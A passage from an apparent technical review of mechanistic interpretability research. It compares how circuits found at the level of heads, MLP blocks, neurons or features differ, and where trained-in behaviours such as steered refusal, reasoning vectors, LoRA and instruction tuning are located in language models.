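Replacing the removed units with averages instead of zeros gave the same contrast, with EAP-IG gaps of 1.6 and 36.1 points. Li and Subramani did not test replacing them with values from the paired corrupted prompt, which would have removed only the difference between the two runs. Their gaps are therefore better evidence about whole units than about a learned signal.

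The two scoring methods also ranked units differently. Their scores for heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of 0.36, and their circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined units, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. At this coarse level, changing the method therefore altered a circuit more than changing the task did. The reverse was true for neurons, where circuits from the two methods shared 16% and circuits for different tasks shared almost nothing.

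### The Mary-and-John exception and the check with features

Removing the neuron circuit for the Mary-and-John task left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani's further experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which repeated the analysis with sparse-autoencoder features, suggests why. When they removed the 256 features shared by at least half of the Mary-and-John prompts, the model still answered every prompt correctly. Removing each prompt's own top 10% of features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, so its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The signal may well be concentrated on each prompt, but a circuit made of shared units leaves it out.

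On the other tasks, features behaved much like neurons. The average specificity gap in Gemma 2 2B was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and addition accounted for most of that difference.

The feature circuits were also about ten times smaller, averaging 226 features against roughly 2,200 neurons. Most of this difference comes from how the researchers applied the 10% rule. For neurons, they took 10% of all 239,616, or about 24,000 per prompt. For features, they took 10% of those with a nonzero score on the prompt, which came to between 1,100 and 3,100, so the feature circuits started out about ten times smaller. The autoencoders also did not capture between 6% and 53% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer, and the researchers left that part in place when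 they removed features.

### What the 10% rule contributes

In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks is 24 units, and the model has 26 MLP blocks. EAP-IG scores MLP blocks so highly that they make up 93.5% of the circuits in this model and 98.5% in its instruction-tuned version.

The 91–100% reuse measured in Gemma 2 2B is not evidence that the model has a stable mechanism for any of these tasks, because choosing MLP blocks at random could produce similar reuse. Suppose MLP blocks always outscore heads, and each prompt's circuit includes a random 24 of the 26 blocks. Each block then appears in about 92% of the prompt circuits, so every task's circuit contains all 26. Reuse is therefore 100%, and the specificity gap is zero because all tasks have the same circuit.

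Circuits can differ more in the other models. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks, so a top-10% circuit contains 70 of these 700 units and must include at least 42 heads. In the Llama and Qwen models, circuits for two tasks shared 45–49% of their combined units, compared with 83–88% in the Gemma models. The specificity gaps were still between −0.6 and 2.7 points.

MLP blocks probably explain this as well. Each task's circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains between 16 and 28 of the 28 blocks. Removing that many blocks, whichever blocks they are, should make a model fail at almost any task, so accuracy would be low in both cases and the gap between them small.

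The large number of MLP blocks in the circuits also weakens the comparison with random sets. Li and Subramani wanted each random set to have as many MLP blocks as the circuit, all drawn from outside it. A circuit that contains more than half of the model's MLP blocks leaves too few for such a set. Removing these circuits may therefore do more damage than removing the random sets simply because the circuits contain more MLP blocks.

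Removing a neuron circuit takes out far less of the model than removing whole blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, neuron circuits contain under 1% of the neurons on average, whereas just three MLP blocks contain 27,648, about 12% of the total. Circuit size clearly affects specificity. When the researchers kept the top 30% of neurons per prompt instead of the top 10%, the average EAP-IG gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. With the top 1% of heads and MLP blocks, the circuit for addition became specific in most models. To separate the effect of granularity from that of size, one could compare removing whole blocks with removing the same number of individual neurons chosen from all layers.

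Circuit size does not explain the whole contrast, though. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the hard science questions has about 173 neurons, while the other five circuits have between 460 and 6,900. Removing those 173 neurons still lowers accuracy on the hard science questions more than removing another task's circuit does on average.

### Which neurons count as units

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the size of a circuit can differ by a factor of 100 depending on what is counted as a "neuron". An MLP block expands its input into a long hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to it, and projects the result back to the width of the residual stream. A researcher can score the entries of either the hidden vector or the block's output, and both look like neuron-level analysis.

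One study compared circuits of hidden entries with circuits of output entries on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The study used 300 pairs of sentences per template to select units and 40 other pairs to test them, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages. Circuits of hidden entries were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries with similar faithfulness.

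A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let $h_j$ be the activation of hidden neuron $j$, and let $w_j$ be the vector it writes, so that the block's output is $m = \sum_j h_j w_j$. If $g$ is the gradient of the metric at $m$, the gradient scores are

$$\text{hidden neuron } j:\ \Delta h_j \,(w_j^\top g), \qquad \text{output entry } i:\ g_i \sum_j \Delta h_j\, w_{ji},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two runs. Both sets of scores have the same sum. Now suppose that only one hidden neuron differs between the runs and has a score of 1. If it writes equally to four output entries with equal gradients, each of them scores 0.25. The effective number of units is 1 in the hidden vector and 4 in the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 entries, so the signal from a single neuron could look distributed across thousands of units.

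Arora, Wu and colleagues think hidden neurons are better units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. This does not apply to the output entries.

When they scored the hidden neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients, keeping only about 200 neurons preserved almost the full effect, and removing those neurons left almost none. They counted a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller at the same faithfulness, although these features are meant to provide a sparser set of units.

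These 200 neurons worked on sentences that the researchers had not used to select them. This result and the low reuse in Li and Subramani's neuron circuits can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Even Li and Subramani's smallest setting, the top 1%, kept at least 2,300 neurons per prompt. If a few hundred neurons account for most of the model's behavior on the task, the rest of each prompt's circuit consists of weakly scoring neurons, which can easily change from one prompt to the next. The agreement sentences also follow fixed templates, so the model is less likely to use different neurons for different sentences.

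The edges between neurons looked much less concentrated than the neurons themselves. Arora, Wu and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons, which gave up to 500,000 candidate edges per example, and needed about a tenth of those edges to pass 80% faithfulness. The same behaviour can therefore depend on a few hundred neurons and tens of thousands of edges. They weighted each edge by multiplying the receiving neuron's score by the share of its activation that came from the sending neuron. Counting only direct effects worked better than including routes through other MLPs, perhaps because such routes add the same signal to several edges.

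### Several steps in one MLP block

Arora, Wu and colleagues also studied individual neurons as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. They found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the top five answers, and selected 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were informative. They sorted these by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six, strengthening or suppressing the group changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states.

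A score for a whole MLP block would have mixed some of these steps together. The block in layer 21 contains neurons from the "state", "Texas" and "say a capital" groups. In most of the 50 questions about capitals, changing the activation of just one neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

The researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and they excluded another 12 from their circuits by hand, so the example does not show that all 257 neurons have clear roles.

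### Searching blocks, heads and neurons together

Both of these studies fix the granularity before each search. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) instead train masks for several granularities at once. In GPT-2 small, every attention block, MLP block, head and neuron has its own mask, about 55,000 in total. The masks work as in Edge Pruning, except that they apply to nodes and training uses a fixed penalty for each unit kept instead of a target size. If the final circuit leaves out a block, it also leaves out everything inside that block.

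The method can therefore drop a whole block, or keep the block and drop most of its neurons. The results varied a lot between tasks:

| | Mary and John | Gendered pronouns | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads kept, of 144 | 21 | 37 | 28 |
| MLP blocks kept, of 12 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Hidden neurons kept within those blocks | 67% | 14% | 30% |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.006 |

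In the pronoun task, the model continues a sentence about someone called Evan with "he" instead of "she". A search over whole blocks could have found the three MLP blocks that matter for this, but it would have hidden the fact that 86% of their hidden neurons can take corrupted values. (For the Mary-and-John task, the paper's summary lists 12,300 active hidden neurons. The layer-by-layer counts add up to 24,564, so 12,300 is the number removed.)

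These percentages also depend on the penalties, which the researchers set separately for each kind of unit. The coefficient was 5.0 for hidden neurons and 0.1 for MLP blocks, where they chose a low value so that training would not remove large units too readily. The search often kept a block and removed many of its neurons, as these coefficients would lead one to expect. Other coefficients might have moved the cuts to a different level.

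Haider and colleagues compare their node-pruning circuits with those from EAP and Edge Pruning by counting attention heads. On the Mary-and-John task, the node-pruning circuit has 21 heads, against 41 for Edge Pruning and 116 for EAP. This comparison favours node pruning, because the other two methods reduce the number of edges and keep a head if even one of its edges remains. Circuits with fewer heads sometimes matched the full model less closely. Edge Pruning had a lower KL divergence than node pruning on the Mary-and-John task (0.36), and EAP had a much lower one on pronouns (0.15). On Greater-Than, node pruning had both the fewest heads and the lowest KL divergence.

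Their circuit for the Mary-and-John task has no attention heads in layers 2 to 9, although Wang and colleagues traced part of the mechanism through heads in those layers. It still has a slightly larger logit difference than the full model, 3.20 compared with 3.18. This is another reason to doubt that a circuit that performs well must contain the mechanism the model normally uses.

### Mixed mechanisms or shared machinery

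Several researchers have taken shared components as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who found that the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani object that circuits for unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, also overlap heavily, so a shared component may be one that every task needs.

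One explanation for the overlap is that an MLP block contains separate mechanisms for different tasks, and a single score for the block combines them. The neuron circuits fit this well, since no two tasks in any of the five models shared more than 19% of their combined neurons, apart from the two sets of science questions. The 173 neurons for the hard science questions and the different groups in layer 21 of Llama also support this explanation. Haider and colleagues' results are weaker support, because a neuron that one task does not need may be unnecessary for other tasks too.

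Alternatively, the blocks may do general work that all tasks depend on, such as turning words into a form that later layers can use. The attention heads offer some evidence of general work of this kind. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One head directs 76% of its attention to the start-of-text marker, a common pattern in which a head effectively does nothing. Another, in layer 15, gives much of its attention to whatever the task is about: 34% to the digits in addition, 47% to the truth values in Boolean expressions and 47% to the names in the Mary-and-John task. This head seems to perform the same retrieval operation for several tasks, though the researchers examined only 16 prompts per task and did not analyse the MLP blocks.

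They also split each pair of coarse circuits into shared units and units that belonged to only one of the two tasks. Removing the shared units did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the units found only in addition's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so a coarse unit can be specific to a task. For the other tasks, removing the exclusive units hurt unrelated tasks about as much as the task they came from, or more. Some of those units may have been selected because of noise in the scoring method.

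A model can have a consistent circuit for a task it cannot do, which is another reason not to read too much into consistency. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through its training and counted only heads and MLP blocks that appeared in at least 95% of prompt circuits. Reuse was highest, at 44–67%, during the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion training tokens, when the model's accuracy was still close to chance on addition, the science questions and the colour questions.

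The MLPs could still contain general machinery even though the neuron circuits overlap little. A block that adds relevant facts about each word, for example, would do the same job for "Dallas" and "banana" using different neurons. It would appear in every task's circuit, but its neurons would change with the prompt and the topic, which is the pattern in the data. A better test would use the same text for different tasks, such as one paragraph followed by a question about either a name or a number. The two circuits should share many neurons if the block does general work and differ if it contains separate mechanisms.

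For now, separate mechanisms better explain the results on the science questions, where removing a small set of neurons did unusually specific damage. Shared mechanisms are a more convincing explanation for the attention heads. The low specificity of the coarse circuits as a whole does not establish which explanation is right, because so many of those circuits contain most of the model's MLP blocks.

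### Making attention sparser after training

A circuit may also be large because nothing in training encouraged the model to use a small one. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, tested whether models need such large circuits by training existing models further with a penalty on attention. In an ordinary head, every token gives some weight to every token it can attend to. They added a gate to each of these links, which they call attention edges. The gate for tokens $i$ and $j$ is open with probability $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and a closed gate blocks the link completely.

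Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the model's prediction loss stays below a target:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $A_l$ is the set of open gates in layer $l$, and $\tau$ is the target loss. The penalty strengthens while the loss is below the target and weakens when it is above.

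The researchers trained all the weights of GPT-2 and used LoRA for OLMo-7B. GPT-2 ended up with 0.22% of its attention edges open and OLMo-7B with 0.44%. The target losses were 3.50 for GPT-2 and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, compared with original losses of 3.48 and 2.25, so performance on ordinary text was slightly worse.

To compare circuits before and after this training, Draye and colleagues patched heads and attention edges one at a time, ranked them by effect, and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the logit difference. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the number of heads needed fell from 61 to 9. Across two tasks in GPT-2 and two in OLMo, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges, so counting only heads would have shown a much smaller change.

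The circuits also take up a larger share of the open edges than before, because the number of open edges fell by a factor of more than 200 in both models, while the number in the circuits fell by a factor of at most 97. Whether the signal became more concentrated therefore depends again on whether we count the edges in a circuit or calculate their share of the open edges. The count is more useful here because the aim was a circuit small enough for a person to examine.

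These results show that a model can perform almost as well with much smaller attention circuits. The original model may not have used those circuits, since the extra training changed its weights and may have replaced one mechanism with another. Comparing each model with a version given the same extra training but without the penalty would help separate the effect of sparsity from that of further training.

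The penalty also applies only to attention, whereas most of the units that Li and Subramani's tasks share in Llama-3.2-3B are MLP blocks. Weight-sparse training, which limits the number of nonzero weights throughout a model, could address both. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that it produces much smaller circuits and neurons that more often have a single meaning, but lists unstable training and difficulty with large models as its main drawbacks. Draye and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with sparse attention from the start would develop different or simpler circuits.

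## Where trained-in behaviours have been located

Researchers have located trained-in behaviours in a tenth of the edges, in MLP blocks, in newly active attention heads and in neurons of the early layers. They also scored different kinds of units and used different scoring methods, so their results may differ partly because of how they measured rather than because of the models.

### Scoring edges over a whole steered response

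Edge attribution normally explains the choice of a single token, whereas refusing a request takes a whole response. In their study of refusal vectors, Cheng and colleagues therefore treated each token of a response as a separate example:

1. Generate a response with the vector switched on, then feed the same text to the model with the vector off, so that both runs see identical tokens.
2. At each position, find the token that each run ranks first. Skip the position if they agree.
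3. Use the logit difference between the two tokens as the metric, and compute an EAP-IG score for every edge.
4. Average each edge's scores over the remaining positions and all responses.

The two runs differ only by the vector $\alpha s$ added at layer $\ell$, so integrated gradients can move from one to the other by gradually turning the vector up:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z_u^{\text{on}} - z_u^{\text{off}})^\top \, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \left. \frac{\partial M}{\partial\, \text{in}_v} \right|_{h^\ell + \frac{i - 1/2}{T}\,\alpha s}.$$

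With $T = 10$, the gradients come from runs at 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95% of full strength. The researchers also swapped the roles of the two runs, using responses the model wrote without the vector, and pooled the scores for harmful and harmless prompts.

### Where the total of 8,790 edges comes from

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0, and the vector enters at layer 15, which leaves 11 layers to score. Each layer has 8 attention heads and one MLP. Pairs of heads share keys and values, so each attention block has 8 query, 4 key and 4 value inputs. The steered residual stream is also a sending node.

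The first of the 11 attention blocks therefore has one node before it, and each later block has nine more. The edges into attention number

$$(8 + 4 + 4) \times \sum_{i=0}^{10} (1 + 9i) = 16 \times 506 = 8{,}096.$$

Each MLP also reads from the eight heads of its own layer, which gives

$$\sum_{i=0}^{10} (9 + 9i) = 594.$$

The output reads from all 99 heads and MLPs and from the steered stream, which adds 100 edges. The total is $8{,}096 + 594 + 100 = 8{,}790$.

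Cheng and colleagues use a head-level graph. They describe their nodes as attention and MLP modules, but their edge total only works out if every head is a separate node. If each attention or MLP block were a single node, the same 11 layers would have 24 nodes, including the steered stream and the output, and $24 \times 23 / 2 = 276$ edges.

### Whether 900 edges are few

Circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.85 with 900 edges in Gemma 2 2B, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama 3.2 3B and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B. That is between 8% and 11% of the edges, which Cheng and colleagues call "highly localized". The shares look very different when we separate the edges by destination. The table gives these shares, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

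| Edges into | Gemma 2 2B, all | Gemma 2 2B, in circuit | Share in circuit, Gemma | Share in circuit, Llama | Share in circuit, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 4,048 | 82 | 2% | 7% | 5% |
| Keys | 2,024 | 5 | 0.2% | 5% | 3% |
| Values | 2,024 | 329 | 16% | 19% | 15% |
| MLPs | 594 | 392 | 66% | 78% | 87% |
| Output | 100 | 92 | 92% | 81% | 94% |
| All | 8,790 | 900 | 10% | 11% | 8% |

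The steering effect can reach the output only through the 100 edges that lead there, and the Gemma circuit keeps 92 of them. It also keeps two thirds of the edges into MLPs. Its overall share of edges is low because it omits most edges between attention heads, which make up 80% of the graph. A few of the 92 output edges may still carry most of the effect. The effective number of output edges would show whether this is so, but the size of the circuit does not.

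These counts also weaken two of the tests. In the first, the edges left after removing the circuit had a faithfulness near zero, but in Gemma only eight of them lead into the output, so they could hardly have done better. Removing smaller circuits gave the same result, which is more informative because more of the output edges remain. It suggests that a smaller set of edges is already necessary for the effect, though not sufficient. In the second test, random circuits twice as large as the real one reached less than 10% faithfulness. This control has the same weakness as the random sets for the copying task, since 1,800 edges drawn uniformly would include only about 20 of the 100 output edges.

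They also trained two more vectors for the same purpose by gradient descent, and each vector still worked well when restricted to another vector's circuit. Smaller circuits overlapped with larger ones by roughly 90% or more. The mix of edge types explains only part of this overlap, since two sets of 900 edges with the mix in the table, but otherwise random, would share about 44% of their edges, compared with 10% for sets drawn uniformly. The circuits overlap this much even though the vectors point in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42.

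The signal would probably look less localised at sublayer level. An edge from an attention block to an MLP contains at most eight head-level edges, so the 392 edges into MLPs must belong to at least 49 edges between blocks. Counting the other edge types the same way brings the minimum to 75 of the 276 edges between blocks, or 27%. A separate search at sublayer level might find a smaller circuit, but translating this one would nearly triple its share of the edges.

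Scoring each token position separately could have the opposite effect, because averaging over positions can merge separate narrow routes into one larger circuit, just as averaging over prompts can. In Gemma, steered responses to 80 harmful prompts supplied 10,280 positions, about 128 per response. Cheng and colleagues note that refusal usually shows early in a response, so comparing the first ten tokens with the rest would be a sensible test.

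### Why queries and keys matter so little

None of the 100 highest-scoring edges in Gemma leads to a query or key. In Llama, 8% of the top 1,000 edges do, and in Qwen, 6% of the top 1,500 do. Edges to queries alone make up 35% of the complete circuit in Llama and 37% in Qwen, which is less than their share of all edges in those models (58% and 65%).

Gradient scores can miss edges into queries and keys because of saturation, so low scores alone would not show that these edges are unimportant. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran the model without steering at each step, saved every attention weight, and used those weights in the steered run. This lowered steering performance by only 8.83% on average, while doing the same with the value vectors lowered it by 64%. In Llama, 44% of the circuit's edges lead to queries or keys, but freezing all attention weights lowered performance by only 11% on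 harmless prompts and 15% on harmful ones. A circuit without those edges would have about 7,600 edges, or 6% of the graph, and might work nearly as well.

Part of this result probably follows from how steering works. The researchers add the same vector $s$ at every token. If we ignore normalisation and position encoding, the attention score between a query token $t$ and a key token $j$ becomes

$$(x_t + s)^\top W_{QK} (x_j + s) = x_t^\top W_{QK} x_j + x_t^\top W_{QK} s + s^\top W_{QK} x_j + s^\top W_{QK} s.$$

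The second and fourth terms are the same for every key token, so the softmax cancels them. Only the third can change where the head attends. The value path has no such protection. Attention weights $a_{tj}$ add up to 1, so each head writes

$$\sum_j a_{tj} W_{OV}(x_j + s) = \sum_j a_{tj} W_{OV}\, x_j + W_{OV}\, s,$$

where $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The extra term $W_{OV}\,s$ reaches the stream wherever the head attends. Removing only this direct contribution from all heads lowered performance by 47%, almost three quarters of the loss from fixing the value vectors entirely.

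A vector added at only a few tokens would make those tokens stand out and might affect attention patterns much more. The finding that refusal steering bypasses queries and keys may therefore reflect uniform steering more than how a model represents refusal.

One can also divide the vector into its individual entries. Setting 85% to 96% of the entries to zero, depending on the model, caused little loss when gradients determined which ones to keep. Removing a random 40% also did little harm, which suggests that many entries carry overlapping parts of the signal.

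### Reasoning vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, studied vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They trained one vector at a time with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and left the model's own weights unchanged. They then compared accuracy on six maths benchmarks with and without the vector.

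Vectors at most layers improved accuracy, so finding a layer where a vector works does not show that reasoning is located only there. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change produced by an early vector was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. By the end of the network, however, vectors from all layers except the last pushed the residual stream in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75.

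The vector at the last layer closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and the fully trained model, mostly by changing the first word of the answer. It made "To" more likely, and adding "To" to each prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. A score for the layer would show a strong direct effect on the output, but only a breakdown by token shows how much of that effect comes from one word. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the vector favoured "Step" as the first word, though its effect was weaker.

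Sinii and colleagues added the vector for the second-to-last layer at different points of the final block. Adding it after attention, so that only the MLP and the output received it, kept more than half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. The value input of one head accounted for the rest of the gain in Qwen, but no single head did in Llama.

Skipping the whole attention block in Llama shows that attention accounts for about 30% of the gain. Many heads probably each add a little, so a study that tested only single heads might have concluded that attention plays no part. But the improvement in reasoning does not require the vector to act through attention, since a new vector trained for the point after attention did as well as the original in both models. This makes sense if a head's main contribution is the constant term $W_{OV}\,s$, because a vector inserted later can include that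 term.

### Attention heads that appear during post-training

When training changes all the weights, researchers have two models to compare. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that become active as models learn to reason. For each model, they selected the 5,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores and removed the weak ones. They called a head emergent if it appeared in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's.

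Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on written solutions activated many attention heads, mostly in the middle and late layers. About half became active within the first 100 steps, and most stayed active. Reinforcement learning with GRPO activated fewer heads, which switched on and off as the reward rose and fell. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, GRPO also activated many heads later in training, so the difference between the two methods may depend on the model.

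One problem with the comparison is that it swaps the clean and corrupted texts between the two models. For the original model, the clean text begins with that model's typical answer, such as "To determine", and the corrupted text begins with the trained model's "Okay, so I have this problem". Each circuit therefore helps to explain how a model continues in its own style, and a head may be new in the trained model's circuit only because the openings differ. Scoring both models on the same clean and corrupted texts would remove this difference.

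A strict cut-off adds noise, because a head can count as new when its strongest edge rises only from rank 5,001 to rank 4,999. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches in one unchanged model return different edges, so the number of new heads should be compared with a baseline from repeated searches in the original model.

To test whether the heads matter, Park and colleagues set five to ten of them to zero in two models trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved from two maths competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC.

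| Heads set to zero | 1.5B model, AIME | 1.5B model, AMC | 7B model, AIME | 7B model, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads from a general-knowledge circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem. In the 7B model, removing the supposed reasoning heads raised the score by four problems. The smaller model's score fell far more without the general-knowledge heads, and its AMC score also fell more without heads from the original circuit. Zeroing about ten of the heads added by fine-tuning on written solutions pushed scores close to zero, but the general-knowledge result shows that removing heads can break a small model without revealing anything specific about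 reasoning.

Counting new units also favours heads over MLP blocks. All the MLP blocks in the original circuit were still there after training, and a block that belongs to both circuits cannot count as new even if its contribution doubles. A coarser check on an 8B Llama model, which compared total scores instead of membership, found increases in the MLPs of later layers as well as in the first attention block. It measured each change as

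$$\frac{I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}}{I_{\text{after}} + I_{\text{before}}},$$

where $I$ is a block's share of the total score. This formula can exaggerate small changes. A block that goes from 0.001% to 0.01% gets 0.82, while one that goes from 10% to 20% gets 0.33.

### LoRA adapters by block, projection and layer

A LoRA adapter confines a trained-in change to a known set of weights. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) attached adapters to the query, key and value matrices in all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained on four datasets covering Chinese and English instructions, code, and dialogue. They scored each part of the model by how much ablating it changed the probability of the adapted model's top token.

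MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the summed scores of all blocks and attention blocks for 41.6%, a modest lead given that the model has equal numbers of each. The MLPs had no adapters, so they store none of the learned change. They pass on and transform what the adapted attention blocks write, which Zuo and colleagues call mediation.

Ablating a block can also remove work that it did before fine-tuning. The researchers' second experiment handles this better by replacing a block's output with the output from a run without the adapter. They report that it reproduced the MLPs' role for two adapter configurations. Ablation scores from the untouched base model also correlated with the scores after training (0.63 to 0.89), so much of what the scores measure may be how sensitive the model is to each layer in general.

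One experiment in the paper removed the adapter from one kind of attention projection at a time. Values accounted for 46% of the effect, and queries and keys for about 27% each. The paper calls this value dominance, but queries and keys together determine where a head attends, so grouping the scores by function would put them ahead of values, at about 54%. This sum is only a rough guide because queries and keys interact, and removing both adapters together would be a better test.

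Either way, attention patterns seem to matter much more here than in refusal steering. This fits the calculation above, since an adapter can change the query and key matrices directly, while a uniform vector can affect attention scores only through one of the three terms it adds.

The layers also differed between datasets. Only layers 0, 1 and 2 were among the seven highest-scoring layers for all four datasets. On average, the top-seven sets for two datasets shared 39.5% of their combined layers. The expected figure would be about 37% if every set contained those three layers and four others chosen at random, so there is little sign of further structure shared by all the tasks.

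The remaining layers could reflect real differences between tasks or just noise. In a 3B model, layers chosen from different sets of 30 inputs from the same task overlapped by 65%. This is well above the 39.5% overlap between tasks, which suggests that some of the differences between tasks are real, although the model and scoring procedure differed. Because the same-task overlap was only 65%, a good part of any ranking also changes with the sample.

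Zuo and colleagues used scores from the base model to choose 8 of 28 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained adapters only there. These adapters averaged 59.1% accuracy on eight commonsense tasks, compared with 56.9% for adapters of the same rank (the inner width of the adapter's matrices) in every layer. This is useful for training, but it doesn't show that the full adapter's effect was concentrated in those eight layers. Training adapters in fewer layers can lead to a different solution, and having fewer parameters to train may itself improve accuracy.

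### Weight patching separates storage from routing

Full fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so researchers need another way to find the ones that matter. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied the weights of one head or neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, keeping the input fixed. If tuning changes only $f_0$ in the two-layer network, copying the tuned model's output of $f_1$ can restore the behaviour, but copying the weights of $f_1$ has no effect.

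Following an instruction takes a whole response, so Sun and colleagues measured an internal state in place of a single token. They averaged the difference in the residual stream between inputs with and without an instruction, which gave a task vector. They then measured how closely the stream $z$ at a chosen layer points along this vector, $F = \text{sim}(z, v)$. The score of a component $c$ is the share of the gap between the models that its weights close:

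$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(\text{base with tuned } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}\right].$$

When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to answer entirely in capital letters, activation patches pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patches pointed mostly to neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Removing the neurons reduced performance more, and restoring them alone recovered more. The researchers conclude that early neurons store much of the learned behaviour, heads in the middle layers route it, and later neurons turn it into words.

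Activation and weight patches gave different results, which is convincing evidence that they locate different things. The evidence that neurons store more than heads is weaker, because the researchers copied all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights, since several heads share the same keys and values. A head's score therefore could not reflect changes stored in the value weights, which had the largest single share in the LoRA experiment. Copying whole attention blocks, with all four matrices, would avoid this problem and might show more storage in attention.

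Like activation patching, patching weights one component at a time can miss changes that only work together, such as when $f_0$ learns to write something new and $f_1$ learns to read it. The early neurons show some sign of this, since no single one accounted for the behaviour but removing a fairly small group could make it collapse abruptly.

To connect heads with neurons, Sun and colleagues traced which weight changes supported the 20 most important heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the neurons found this way overlapped by an average of 35% with those found by weight patching, and by 54% for the best-matching head. The overlap supports their account, but both scores multiply a gradient by the same weight changes, so neurons whose weights changed a lot tend to rank highly in both.

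Exact weight patching of every neuron took about 25 hours for this model, while a gradient estimate took six seconds. The two methods agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model, but only 49% in a 13B model. Claims about particular neurons in larger models therefore need to be checked with exact patching, even if the general pattern across layers holds.

Sun and colleagues recovered a substantial part of instruction following by copying only the top 5% of head and neuron weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, 5% of the neurons is about 11,500, so the behaviour is less concentrated than the percentage suggests. The location also varied with the instruction. When they restored the 2,000 neurons they had found for one kind of instruction, that kind usually improved most. They studied only six kinds, chosen because their task vectors were reliable, so behaviours without such a clear internal direction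 may be stored differently. They describe the locations they found as "granularity-dependent".

### The cases by unit and verdict

| Behaviour | Unit | Verdict | How another unit could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal under steering | Edges between heads, MLPs and the output | 8–11% of edges suffice, and few of the strongest lead to queries or keys | In Gemma, the same circuit covers at least 27% of the edges between blocks; separate circuits for each token might be smaller |
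| Maths reasoning, vector at the last layer | Layer | The vector acts directly on the output | By token, much of the gain comes from the first word |
| Maths reasoning, vector at the second-to-last layer | Parts of the final block | The MLP and the direct route to the output carry most of the gain | In Llama, attention matters as a block, but no single head accounts for its share |
| Reasoning after post-training | Attention heads | New heads appear, with mixed evidence that they matter | Scores for whole blocks also show changes in the MLPs |
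| LoRA fine-tuning | Blocks, projections and layers | MLPs carry slightly more than attention, and values have the largest single share | Queries and keys together exceed values |
| Instruction following after tuning | Weights of heads and neurons | Early neurons store the behaviour and middle heads route it | Whole attention blocks, including key and value weights, might store more |
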